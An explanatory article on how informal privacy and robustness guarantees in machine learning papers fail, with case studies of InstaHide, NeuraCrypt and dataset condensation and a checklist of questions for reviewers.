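# Informal guarantees in machine learning safety papers and how reviewers can catch them

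## What a guarantee says and where it can fail

In machine learning, a guarantee is a claim that a bad outcome cannot happen, or happens no more often than a stated rate, for every case in a stated class. Researchers offer guarantees about privacy (a trained model does not reveal whose records it learned from), robustness (small changes to an input do not change the model's answer) and unlearning (a model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data). A developer may also include such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

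Most evidence of safety comes from a team that builds a defence, attacks it with the methods it can think of, and reports that the attacks failed. A guarantee is stronger because it means that no attack in the stated class can succeed, including those the team did not think of. Some papers claim a guarantee when all they have is a list of failed attacks, or a theorem about something else. Such a claim is an informal guarantee, meaning one that is worded or used as a guarantee but whose definition, assumptions, proof or implementation does not support it.

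Readers have good reason to treat a real guarantee as stronger than a test result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion tries, and an attacker does not search at random. It calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks is always finite. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original papers had tried to evaluate them with attacks tailored to the defence. Similarly, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) argues that a privacy measurement based on today's attacks is unlikely to stay valid as the field moves on.

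### The attacker in the claim

A guarantee covers every case in a stated class, and in security work the threat model defines that class by setting out what an attacker knows, controls and wants. For an image classifier, the threat model might describe an attacker who can read the whole network, can change each pixel only slightly, and wants to cause any wrong label. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who may rewrite the network's weights defeats any defence.

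Kerckhoffs' principle is a long-standing rule in security that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence it targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes it as an attack constructed after the defence is fully specified and limited only by the threat model. The term also covers an attack whose steps depend on what the system has already revealed, as when an attacker studies one answer before choosing the next question.

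### Three guarantees and their formulas

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. Take two datasets D and D′ that are neighbours, meaning that they differ in a single record, and run the same randomised training algorithm A on each. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

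Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. The parameter δ is a small allowance for rare events, often about 0.00001. Papers differ on what counts as a neighbour. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) adds or removes one record, while *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) replaces one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same algorithm can have up to twice the ε when neighbours differ by a replacement. Anyone comparing two values of ε should check which definition each one uses.

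The formula becomes easier to read with an attacker in it. Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. It is a modest aim, but an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was present certainly cannot extract its contents. Suppose that the record is in D and missing from D′, and let S be the set of trained models for which the attacker answers "present". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate (TPR), the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR), and rearranging gives

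(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ exp(ε)

Since the definition covers every set S, this bound holds for every rule an attacker could use to decide, including rules nobody has thought of and rules that need unlimited computing power.

With ε = 0.21, exp(ε) is about 1.23. An attacker who wrongly answers "present" for 1% of absent records can correctly answer "present" for at most about 1.23% of present ones. With ε = 8, exp(ε) is about 2,981, and the same calculation gives a limit of 2,981%, which doesn't constrain the true positive rate. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also gives the mirror-image inequality, which bounds the true negative rate in terms of the false negative rate. Adding the two inequalities, and leaving δ aside, shows that an attacker facing a record that is present half the time can be right at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)) of the time. That is 55.2% for ε = 0.21, a little better than tossing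 a coin, and 99.97% for ε = 8.

Papers offer ε = 8 mostly because smaller values reduce accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, where the best model with ε near 1 reached 60% accuracy and anything above 80% required an ε of about 8. Models without privacy exceed 99%. A large ε can also arguably look worse than it is. Cyffers compares two surveys in which each respondent gives the true answer 75% of the time and otherwise picks another answer at random. ε is about 1.1 for a yes-or-no question but about 9.3 for a choice among 3,790 emoji, because with so many options the true answer is much more likely than any particular false one. The bound describes the worst case, and it is hard to know how close a trained model comes to it, but the guarantee is only as strong as that bound, which is very weak at ε = 8.

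A robustness certificate concerns one input at a time. If F is the classifier, x the input and r the certified radius, the certificate establishes that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where ‖x′ − x‖ is a measure of distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel. *Robust Privacy* (2026) divides the methods into two families. Deterministic ones compute a cautious over-estimate of how far the network's outputs could move. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and derives a radius from the votes, which is valid except with a small failure probability that the user chooses. *RRISE* (2026) reports up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph for the original version of the method.

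Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, write the certificate with the true label y in place of F(x). This makes the claim stronger, because the prediction must be correct as well as stable. Checking it requires knowing the true label, which is easy on a test set but usually impossible once the network is in use.

For unlearning, the yardstick is a model that developers retrain from scratch without the deleted data. Let U be the model after unlearning and R the retrained model. Certified unlearning requires that, for every set S of possible models,

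Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, took this form from differential privacy. Actual retraining satisfies it with ε = 0, at full cost, and the point of an unlearning method is to come close for less. Heuristic methods, such as training a little longer on the remaining data, offer no value of ε at all.

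### Proofs bound harm from above, attacks from below

Every algorithm has a true ε, the smallest value for which the DP inequality holds at a given δ. Usually nobody can compute it, but a proof gives an upper bound and an attack gives a lower bound.

Suppose an attack labels 10% of present records and 1% of absent records as "present". The ratio of these rates is 10, so the true ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, ignoring δ and sampling error. This refutes a claim of ε = 0.21 but is consistent with a claim of ε = 8. If the attack does no better than chance, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the experiment shows only that ε is at least 0, which is true of every algorithm.

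In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) refuted a claimed privacy guarantee. They ran a privacy audit, which attacks an algorithm to obtain a statistical lower bound on its ε, on a system with a claimed ε of 0.21 and found that the true value was above 2.79. They also note that a failed attack would not have confirmed the guarantee, because the guarantee covers all records and they had tested only one.

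Modi and colleagues got an ambiguous result. They added a filter to DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, and the lower bound from existing audits dropped to about zero while the proved upper bound stayed the same. They say that either the filtered method is far more private than the theory shows or the audits are too weak to detect the leak. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) are similarly cautious in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. Their audit of certified unlearning methods gave very small lower bounds, which they describe only as failing to falsify the guarantees. For heuristic methods, the lower bounds often exceeded 50 or 60, which shows that those methods did not remove the data's influence.

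Likewise, a single altered input that changes the label inside the certified radius refutes a robustness certificate. As Jung and Szyller note, it does not refute a statement such as "90% accuracy under this attack", which already allows for failures. The altered input must also lie within the threat model. If a defence claims to resist changes up to a given size on one measure of distance, Carlini and colleagues would not count an attack as a break if its changes are small only on some other measure, though it may be worth publishing.

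### From definition to deployed system

A guarantee depends on five things: a definition, a set of assumptions, a proof, the code and the deployed system. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold. When an attack's lower bound is higher than a proof's upper bound, something is wrong, but the bounds alone are not enough to locate the failure.

A guarantee can fail because its definition is too weak, which better proofs or cleaner code would not fix. Guo and colleagues show why it is not enough to define unlearning as ending up with parameters close to those of the retrained model. In their example, each training record has a feature of its own, and the model gives that feature a weight of zero unless the record was in the data. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to nearly zero meets the definition, but anyone who sees a nonzero weight still knows that the record was there.

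Failed assumptions are harder to notice. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed et al., 2025) proves a guarantee for developers who no longer have the original data and use a substitute dataset. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, roughly an error surface shaped like a single bowl, which deep networks do not generally have. It also requires the exact statistical distance between the original and substitute data. That distance is unknown in practice, so the paper uses a heuristic estimate, which may weaken the guarantee, according to its abstract.

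A proof can be wrong. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems. Other researchers later found an error in the proof, but Adam continued to work well in practice. An error in a proof removes a reason for confidence in a method but does not show that the method will fail.

The system with the claimed ε of 0.21 had a fault in its code. Private training adds random noise to hide each record's influence, and the program added too little. Tramèr and colleagues found no fault in the underlying theory.

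The last link is the system that people use. Cyffers describes models that developers first train on public data and then adapt with differential privacy on private data. If the public data already contains some of the private records, the finished model can expose them even if the proof and code for the private stage are correct, because the privacy analysis left out the earlier stage. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "privacy hazards" for pitfalls like this, which arise when people put the mathematics into practice. It gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database, which no choice of ε and δ above zero can support.

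The chain also gives reviewers an order in which to check a paper. It makes sense to ask whether the theorem concerns the right thing before comparing code with it, and whether any real system meets its assumptions before checking a long proof.

### Mathiness

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) is an early complaint that machine learning papers use mathematics as decoration. It borrows the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer, who meant writing that mixes words and symbols without tying them tightly together, and so "leaves ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". A vague definition can then hide a problem in the theory, while the equations make a weak argument in the prose look stronger. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations.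 The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not defending the practice. Lipton and Steinhardt both list examples from their own work, including a theorem in one of Steinhardt's papers that had little bearing on the algorithm it accompanied.

A reviewer who suspects mathiness may be looking at any of three things, and they call for different responses.

An honest heuristic is a method supported by evidence but not proof, and presented as such. Modi and colleagues, for example, write that their measured lower bound is not a formal guarantee against all attacks. That statement is unobjectionable, and the useful response is to try a stronger attack. Readers can be misled, however, when an abstract or someone else's summary omits the qualification.

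A true theorem about the wrong property is harder to deal with, because no attack can refute it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same 75% confidence. Every input receives a valid robustness certificate, but the classifier is useless. They add that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, so a certificate alone does not show whether the label is right. They worry that the word "certified" leads people to expect security in general and perhaps to skip other protections. The reviewer has to compare the theorem with the sentence in the abstract that it is meant to support, and ask for one of them to change if they don't match.

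A false theorem is the easiest of the three to settle once someone finds a counterexample or a faulty step in the proof. It can also address the wrong kind of problem. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that the theorem in the Adam paper covered convex problems, while the paper was about non-convex ones. Repairing the theorem's faulty proof would not fix that mismatch.

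## Write the claim down so that it could be refuted

A reviewer's first job is to find the sentence that promises something, often in the abstract, and rewrite it to state which data it covers, which attacker it assumes and how likely the bad outcome is. Informal claims tend to leave out quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some" that specify how many cases a claim covers. A claim is refutable if some possible finding would show it to be false. "Our method protects privacy" does not meet that test until the paper defines what counts as a failure. A refutable version is "No attacker who sees only the encoded images can recover one of them with a year of computing", since recovering a single image under those conditions would disprove it.

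*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, ICML 2020) proposed a way for hospitals and other owners of sensitive images to train a neural network together without showing each other the images. It won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize about a month after other researchers had published an attack that broke it.

### How InstaHide encodes an image

InstaHide replaces each private image with an encoded version and trains only on the encodings. In the stronger form of the scheme, the owner picks a second private image at random, plus k − 2 images from a large public collection such as ImageNet. Huang and colleagues recommend a k of 4 to 6. The owner draws random weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the k images, pixel by pixel. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the last step flips the sign of each pixel with probability one half. In symbols, the encoding is

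x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λₖpₖ₋₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the private images, the p's are public images, the λ's are the weights, σ is a random pattern of +1 and −1, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The owner averages the labels of the two private images with the same weights and attaches the result. Each pass through the data uses fresh random choices, so a training run of 50 passes produces 50 rounds of encodings.

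InstaHide was appealing because of its accuracy. With k = 6, it reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training and 72% for the differentially private result that Huang and colleagues cite.

### Rewriting the promise

The abstract calls InstaHide a "simple encryption" and says that "successfully attacking privacy requires attackers to solve a difficult computational problem". The wording seems to cover every image and every attacker.

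The problem is related to k-vector subset sum, in which someone publishes a long list of vectors and the sum of k of them, and the task is to find which ones were summed. When the vectors are chosen to make the problem hard, researchers expect that nobody can do much better than trying every combination. Huang and colleagues estimate that, with about 10 million public images, such a search would take 10^(7(k−2)) steps, or 10^28 for k = 6.

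The theory supports roughly this claim, with its quantifiers written out: "If k-vector subset sum is as hard as people believe, then for every fast method of identifying the public images, there is some collection of pixel values on which the method fails." The owner of private photographs needs a different guarantee: "For real photographs, no attacker who sees all the encodings and has at most a stated amount of computing recovers a recognisable private image with more than a stated probability."

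The theory covers some collections of pixel values, but the owner cares about real photographs. It is also about identifying public images, which an attacker may not need to do. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that images are not worst-case vectors, and for real images they rely on experiments in which the obvious attacks failed. They also show that such estimates of an attack's running time can be too high. Without the sign flips, a search over combinations of N public images would seem to take about N^(k−1) steps, but an attacker can compare the mixture with one public image at a time and finish in roughly Nk steps.

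### The challenge and the attack

Huang and colleagues also released a public challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images (k = 6). An attack would succeed if it "substantially recovers a significant fraction of original images". This criterion is loose, but an attack can pass or fail it. According to *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020), the challenge came out four months after people began discussing the paper, and the first solution followed within about a week.

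Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered close likenesses of all 100 images. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the random signs, then trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings share a private image. The network was right 91% of the time, which was enough to sort the encodings into 100 overlapping groups, one for each private image. Each group held about 100 encodings, because every encoding contains two private images.

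Finally, they reconstructed the image behind each group. The attached labels reveal most of the mixing weights, and the public images behave like random noise that averages out over many encodings. An optimiser searches for the private images that leave the least noise unexplained. The attack never identifies the public images, so it doesn't have to solve the subset-sum problem. Carlini and colleagues report that a larger k, which was supposed to add security, improves the attack because the noise becomes smoother.

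The challenge took them under an hour once they had trained the network. Carlini estimates that the whole attack takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which costs less than $20 to rent for that long. A separate attack recovered the original images exactly for about $4, because the code drew its random signs from a generator whose internal state an attacker can work out. A better generator would prevent this second attack, so only the first shows a flaw in the scheme itself.

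### What no instance encoding can offer

An instance encoding is any method that transforms training examples before an ordinary learning algorithm uses them. Carlini and colleagues summarise their impossibility result by saying that an encoding is not "strongly private" if people can use it to learn two distinct functions. Strong privacy means that an attacker who picks two examples with the same label cannot tell which one the owner encoded.

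Intuitively, an attacker can learn anything from encodings that a model can. A model that recognises cats does not distinguish between two cat pictures, but a second model that recognises outdoor scenes may. With enough different models, the combined answers identify a single photograph.

The most general version of the theorem gives the attacker an advantage of only about 1/(3n) for a dataset of n examples. With 10,000 examples, the attacker would be right about 50.003% of the time. This rules out the standard that cryptographers expect of encryption, where the advantage must be negligible, but not differential privacy, which at ε = 1 allows an attacker to be right up to 73% of the time. Carlini and colleagues prove a much larger advantage for encodings that work on one example at a time and support many different functions.

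They also say that the result does not rule out schemes that leak some information about an image but prevent anyone from reconstructing it. The general theorem also assumes that the encoder has no information about the function to be learned beyond the training data. An encoder that already had every correct label could publish the labels alone, which would hide everything else but leave nothing to learn. Anyone who proposes a new instance encoding should therefore say which weaker form of privacy it aims for.

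### The authors' reply and the charge of unrefutability

Sanjeev Arora, *InstaHide*'s senior author, replied that it "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", as Carlini quotes him. Carlini concedes that RSA, a widely used encryption method, also has no proof of security. He objects that the paper had not mentioned this limited aim before the attack, though the revised version does. Moderate protection that takes little compute is a reasonable goal, but a paper claiming moderate security should state how much effort by an attacker the method should withstand.

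In the revised paper, Huang and colleagues add that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset size, which matters little for 100 images but a lot for a large hospital's dataset. They also point out that the attacker needs the encodings. In federated learning, where participants share only model updates, an attacker would first have to recover the encodings from those updates. These limits are fair, and the attack did not break a large federated system.

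The paper argues that federated learning is secure because an attacker who sees the updates can do no more than one who sees every encoding. If the encodings reveal the images, this argument gives no assurance of security, and the federated case needs separate evidence. The paper also suggests that clients with little computing power could send their encodings to a central server, which is the setting the attack covers.

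Carlini argues more broadly that *InstaHide* made no refutable privacy claim, and that only the challenge made a refutation possible. This seems right about the abstract but too strong for the whole paper. Huang and colleagues conjectured that it is hard to pick out the encodings that came from one image, and hard to recover that image. The attack did both. These conjectures appear in the revised paper, but the security analysis probably predates the attack, since Huang and colleagues write in a footnote that the attack may require changes to it.

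The conjectures do not specify how hard the tasks should be. Without a written threshold, an attack that costs $20 for 100 images, or 20 cents an image, could count as a failure or an acceptable risk, and Arora could still call it "not yet a cost-effective attack in the intended settings".

The one definite number, 10^28, was for an attacker with a single encoding of an image. Carlini and colleagues attacked that case too, with k = 4 and a known set of 9,900 public images. They used a neural network to guess the missing signs, then a similarity search that identified all three public images in 69% of cases, so that those images could be subtracted. Huang and colleagues had tried a similar attack with k = 6 and randomly cropped public images, and its top 100 candidates included at least one of the correct public images only about 5% of the time. The evidence against the security of a single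 encoding at the strongest settings is therefore weaker than the evidence from the challenge.

### A repair and the next attack

Data augmentation means cropping, shifting or rotating images before training. InstaHide's code already offered it, but the challenge did not use it. Luo, Xiao and colleagues found in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2021) that augmenting the private images before mixing them defeats the first attack, because an image's pixels no longer line up from one encoding to the next. A paper reporting only that result could have truthfully described the repaired scheme as secure against the best known attack.

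Luo and colleagues then built an attack on the repaired scheme. They designed a comparison network that gives more weight to the centre of each image. With shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the older design. A second network aligns the encodings in a group, merges them and removes the noise. It restored private images from far fewer than 50 encodings each. The claim that the repaired scheme resisted the first attack was refutable and true, but that resistance gave the owner of the images almost no protection.

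### NeuraCrypt, which had a definition

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, took more care over definitions. They wanted hospitals to be able to publish X-rays for anyone to train on. The hospital cuts each X-ray into patches, runs them through a neural network with secret random weights, shuffles the results and publishes them with the diagnosis. Yala and colleagues call a scheme perfectly private if

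Pr[X | encodings and labels] = Pr[X | labels]

where X is the hospital's set of images. An attacker who sees the encodings then learns no more about the originals than the labels already give away. The definition allows the attacker unlimited computing power and knowledge of every possible image and its label.

The paper proves that an ideal encoder, which randomly swaps images that share a label, meets this definition. Nobody can build this encoder, because that would require knowing all possible images and their labels. The paper approximates it with a random neural network and states that the guarantee does not extend to the network, so "its privacy must be tested empirically".

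They set two public challenges for this purpose. In the first, the attacker receives a set of original X-rays and their encodings in scrambled order, and has to match them. Random matching gets one right on average, however many images there are. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine. They started with a network that could tell with about 70% accuracy whether an original patch and an encoded patch belonged together. They used it to build a matching that was 2% correct, then used each matching to improve the next, reaching 50% and then 100%.

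Yala and colleagues accepted that NeuraCrypt was insecure in this setting, but objected that an attacker who already holds all the originals has no reason to attack. They also noted that their second challenge, in which the attacker has only the encodings and other public X-rays, remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues answered that a scheme meeting the paper's own definition would have made the matching impossible. A real attacker could also get some originals, for example by having a scan at the hospital, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that about 60 matched pairs would be enough to determine the secret network. They concede that they cannot break NeuraCrypt from encodings alone. But a hospital cannot take back published data, so an attack discovered ten years later would still expose the patients.

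The definition strictly applied only to the ideal encoder, and Carlini and colleagues complain that the working scheme had no definition. Still, both sides agreed on what had failed and could name the question still open. In the InstaHide dispute, the two sides were still arguing about what the paper had promised. A refutable claim that fails seems clearly better for the field than a vague one that survives, because the next researcher knows what to fix and a hospital knows what not to rely on. The benefit is smaller if the precise claim is about an ideal system that nobody will run, since a hurried reader may take the theorem as support for the real one.

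Public challenges helped in both cases, mostly because people solved them. An unsolved challenge is weak evidence unless capable people are known to have spent time on it. It also tests only the settings its designers chose.

### Wording that should make a reviewer stop

Some terms have a strict meaning in cryptography and a loose one elsewhere. In cryptography, "indistinguishable" normally means that no efficient attacker can tell two things apart noticeably better than by guessing. Huang and colleagues used the word in a caption for histograms of encodings that looked alike, and put a statistical test in an appendix. The network that broke the challenge could still correctly tell 91% of the time whether two encodings shared an image.

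It often helps to send the authors the rewritten claim and ask whether they accept it. The wording itself usually suggests a more specific question:

| Wording in the paper | Question for the authors |
|---|---|
| "Encryption", without a security definition | What should an attacker be unable to tell apart, and how much better than guessing may they do? |
| "Indistinguishable", supported by a plot | Does a classifier trained to tell the two apart do better than chance? |
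| "An attacker must solve a hard problem" | Is the problem hard on the data people will use, and does every attack have to solve it? |
| "Lightweight" or "practical" security | How cheap would an attack have to be for you to call the scheme broken? |
| "Secure against known attacks" | Which attack did you design for this scheme, and what result would have made you withdraw the claim? |
| "Approximates" a provably private scheme | Which part of the proof still holds for the version people will run? |
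| "Nobody has solved our challenge" | Who has tried, for how long, and does it use the weakest settings you recommend? |

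## Check whether the assumptions already contain the conclusion

A correct proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Once a claim is precise enough to refute, the reviewer should list every assumption behind it and ask whether each one would give the result even without the proposed method, whether it holds for the system in the experiments, and whether anyone can measure it. Authors rarely number all their assumptions, so the list should include those in the wording of the theorem and in the middle of the proof.

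*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) argued that a technique for speeding up training also protects the privacy of the people whose data it uses. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML. Later that year, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) found major flaws in both its theory and its experiments.

### How dataset condensation works

Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. A model trained on the small set is meant to perform almost as well as one trained on the large set. For instance, 5,000 photographs of horses might become 50 artificial images.

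Dong and colleagues focus on a version called distribution matching. The algorithm initialises a few synthetic images with random noise or real photographs from the private data. It passes the synthetic images and the private data through a randomly initialised neural network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. It then adjusts the synthetic images to bring their average features closer to those of the private data, and repeats this with new random networks.

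This might protect privacy because each private record is one of thousands in an average and should leave little trace. The abstract says that the paper will "theoretically prove" that one record has a limited effect on the trained model, of order m/n for m synthetic images made from n private ones. This means the effect is at most some constant times m/n, but the paper gives no value for the constant.

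### Take the method out of the theorem

Dong and colleagues list four numbered assumptions, but the theorem and its proof need several more. The features must come from a linear function instead of a neural network. The record in question must not be one of those used to initialise the synthetic images. Near the end, the proof also assumes that a certain constant changes little with the size of the synthetic set.

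The most important of the numbered assumptions concerns the models that training produces. It states that a training set T leads to a model θ with probability

Pr[θ | T] = exp(−Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ)) / K

where ℓ(θ, xᵢ) is the model's loss, or error, on record xᵢ, the sum runs over all the records, and K is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Models with a low total loss are more likely, but no model is certain.

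Suppose the loss on a single record always lies between 0 and R. Replacing one record changes the sum by at most R, so the exponential and K each change by a factor of at most exp(R). The probability of any model therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2R), which satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 2R and δ = 0. Carlini and colleagues point out that the assumed formula is the exponential mechanism, a standard tool that is private by construction.

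This argument doesn't use condensation. It would apply equally to a model trained directly on the private photographs, so the assumption alone implies that all training is private. Condensation does shrink the bound by a factor of about m/n in the linear case, because removing one private record moves each synthetic image only slightly. But the bound is finite only because of the assumption.

Dong and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the optimisation algorithm and the hardware produce different parameters each time a model is trained. This shows that training is somewhat random, but not that the randomness follows this formula or is enough to hide a record. They took the formula from earlier work on membership inference, which used it partly to design attacks. Carlini and colleagues call that use harmless because it did not support a privacy guarantee.

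The assumption is also hard to reconcile with how networks behave. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) attacked networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. They tested the attack on deliberately mislabelled images, which networks tend to memorise. It identified 100% of the images that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those that were not. If R were 1, ε would be 2, and the attack could have identified at most about 0.74% of the images that were in the training data. The measured result requires an R of at least about 3.5, which makes ε about 7. Either the assumption is false for these networks or the privacy it provides is very weak.

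Checking the formula directly would require estimating a probability distribution over all the parameters of a network, which nobody can do for networks of a useful size. The theorem also depends on a bound on the size of the data and on how fast the loss can change from one image to another. The paper does not measure this rate for its networks, so even a reader who accepts every assumption cannot calculate ε.

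The proof also omits the logarithms of the two normalising constants. This error can be fixed, because the logarithms obey a similar bound. A reviewer who checked the algebra but not the assumptions could have found the error, seen it fixed and approved the theorem.

### A theorem about a simplified stand-in

Researchers often prove a result for a simple system because the real one is too complicated. This is reasonable if the simple system shares the property that matters. In *Privacy for Free*, the simple system extracts features with a linear function, and condensation then reduces to

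sᵢ* = sᵢ − mean(S) + mean(T)

where sᵢ is a starting image, S is the set of starting images, T is the private data for one class and sᵢ* is the finished synthetic image. The algorithm shifts every starting image by the same amount, so that their average matches the private average.

If the starting images are a random sample of the private photographs, their average is already close to the private average, so the shift is tiny and the "synthetic" images are almost exact copies of private ones. If the starting images are noise, the result is the same noise centred on the private average. Carlini and colleagues add that people often preprocess data so that its average is zero, in which case the algorithm does nothing.

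A method that learns only an average reveals little about any one record, but a model also learns very little from it. Dong and colleagues report about 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the linear version started from noise, where guessing would give 10%. The neural network version used in their main experiments reached 59%. The theorem therefore covers the linear version, which hardly works, but not the neural network version that produced the main results.

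They try to extend the result to other networks. For a network with one extra layer, they show that the algorithm still pulls something like the averages of the two sets together, and they find that the distance between the averages also falls for a convolutional network. But the privacy proof needs the whole formula above, in which the synthetic images depend on the private data only through its average. Two sets can have the same average even if one contains a recognisable private photograph.

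One of their own observations suggests that the extension fails. They think that with the extra layer, a synthetic image may be the average of a group of similar photographs, such as brown horses facing right on grass. If that group has 20 photographs, each has a weight of 1/20, however large the dataset is. A bound that relies on each record having a weight of 1/n would no longer hold.

### Work out the ceiling before believing the score

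The experiments measured attack advantage, which is twice the amount by which an attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%. On CIFAR-10, with synthetic images started from noise, Dong and colleagues reported an advantage of 1.06%, plus or minus 1.20 percentage points. Their baseline, which trained on a small random sample of the private data, had an advantage of 92.8%. The two experiments tested different things, so the gap between their results doesn't show an enormous improvement.

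For distribution matching, the attacker had to identify members among all the private records. For the baseline, half of the test records were records the model had directly trained on, and the other half were private records left out of the sample. Carlini and colleagues reran the baseline test with the distribution matching protocol and measured an advantage of 1.6%. The difference between 1.6% and 1.06% is well within the margin of error.

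A reviewer could have spotted the problem without running any code. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the experimenters choose half of them as members. The baseline trains on a small sample of the members. The best possible attacker recognises every image in that sample. It learns nothing about the other images, so its best strategy is to answer "not a member" for all of them.

If the sample is 1% of the members, it has 250 images. The attacker is right about those 250 and about all 25,000 non-members, which is 50.5% of the pool, so its advantage is 1%. If the sample is 1% of the whole pool, it has 500 images, and the attacker is right 51% of the time, for an advantage of 2%.

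Carlini and colleagues say they sampled 1% of the members, but they give the ceiling as 2%, and their measured 1.6% would be above a ceiling of 1%. Dong and colleagues treat a ratio of 0.01 as 50 images per class, or 500 in all. The sample was therefore almost certainly 500 images, and the critique's wording is loose. Whether the ceiling was 1% or 2%, an advantage of 92.8% was impossible in the test used on distribution matching.

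The original paper did contain a fairer comparison, which started distribution matching from real photographs and tested it in the same way as the baseline. The attacker's advantage was 64.2% on CIFAR-10, lower than the baseline's 92.8% but still severe. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it was 83.7%, compared with 21% for the baseline. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that starting from real photographs leaks membership.

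The phrase "for free" is also hard to defend. Carlini and colleagues note that the best ordinary models exceed 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 59% is a large drop. They trained the same network with DP-SGD and reached 61% with a proved ε of 8. Earlier work had reached 64% with ε = 2.

### A lower bound used as a guarantee

Dong and colleagues also reported an "empirical budget" of 2.30 for distribution matching, calculated as the logarithm of the ratio of a membership inference attack's true positive rate to its false positive rate. They compared this number with the proved ε of private synthetic data generators. On FashionMNIST, distribution matching reached 85% accuracy at that empirical budget, and one of the private generators reached 55% with a proved ε of 2.

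An attack can only give a lower bound on ε, while the generators' values are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't show which method is more private. Carlini and colleagues argue that 2.30 is not even a valid lower bound, because it comes from a single point on the attack's results with no confidence interval. Dong and colleagues state that the empirical value is not equivalent to the real ε. They justify the comparison by assuming that this type of attack is the only threat, which again assumes the conclusion.

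The figure was also an average over many records, which can hide how exposed some of them are. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, an attacker can determine membership perfectly for 10% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The attacker correctly flags 55% of members and wrongly flags 45% of non-members. The ratio of these rates is 1.22 and its logarithm is 0.2, which looks very private even though one person in ten has no privacy.

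To test a harder case, they built two versions of CIFAR-10 that were identical except that the first class contained one photograph in one version and two in the other. They started distribution matching from noise, trained many models on the results and could tell the two versions apart 100% of the time. This shows that distribution matching is not differentially private in any useful sense, since the definition applies to all datasets, including strange ones. The result does not contradict the theorem, which requires far more private images than synthetic ones.

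### The repair and the retest

Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and the conference's page for *Privacy for Free* shows no correction. Bo Zhao, one of the three authors, later discussed experiments on condensation with Zhao and Zhang, who thank him in their paper.

*Differentially Private Dataset Condensation* (Zheng and Li, 2024), presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference, repaired the method. Its main algorithm also matches average features, but it first scales down any private image's feature vector that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much one record can contribute. It then adds random noise to the sum of the vectors. The proof no longer depends on how training behaves, because the algorithm itself adds the randomness, and anyone can read the amount in the code. The proof also holds for neural networks, not just linear functions.

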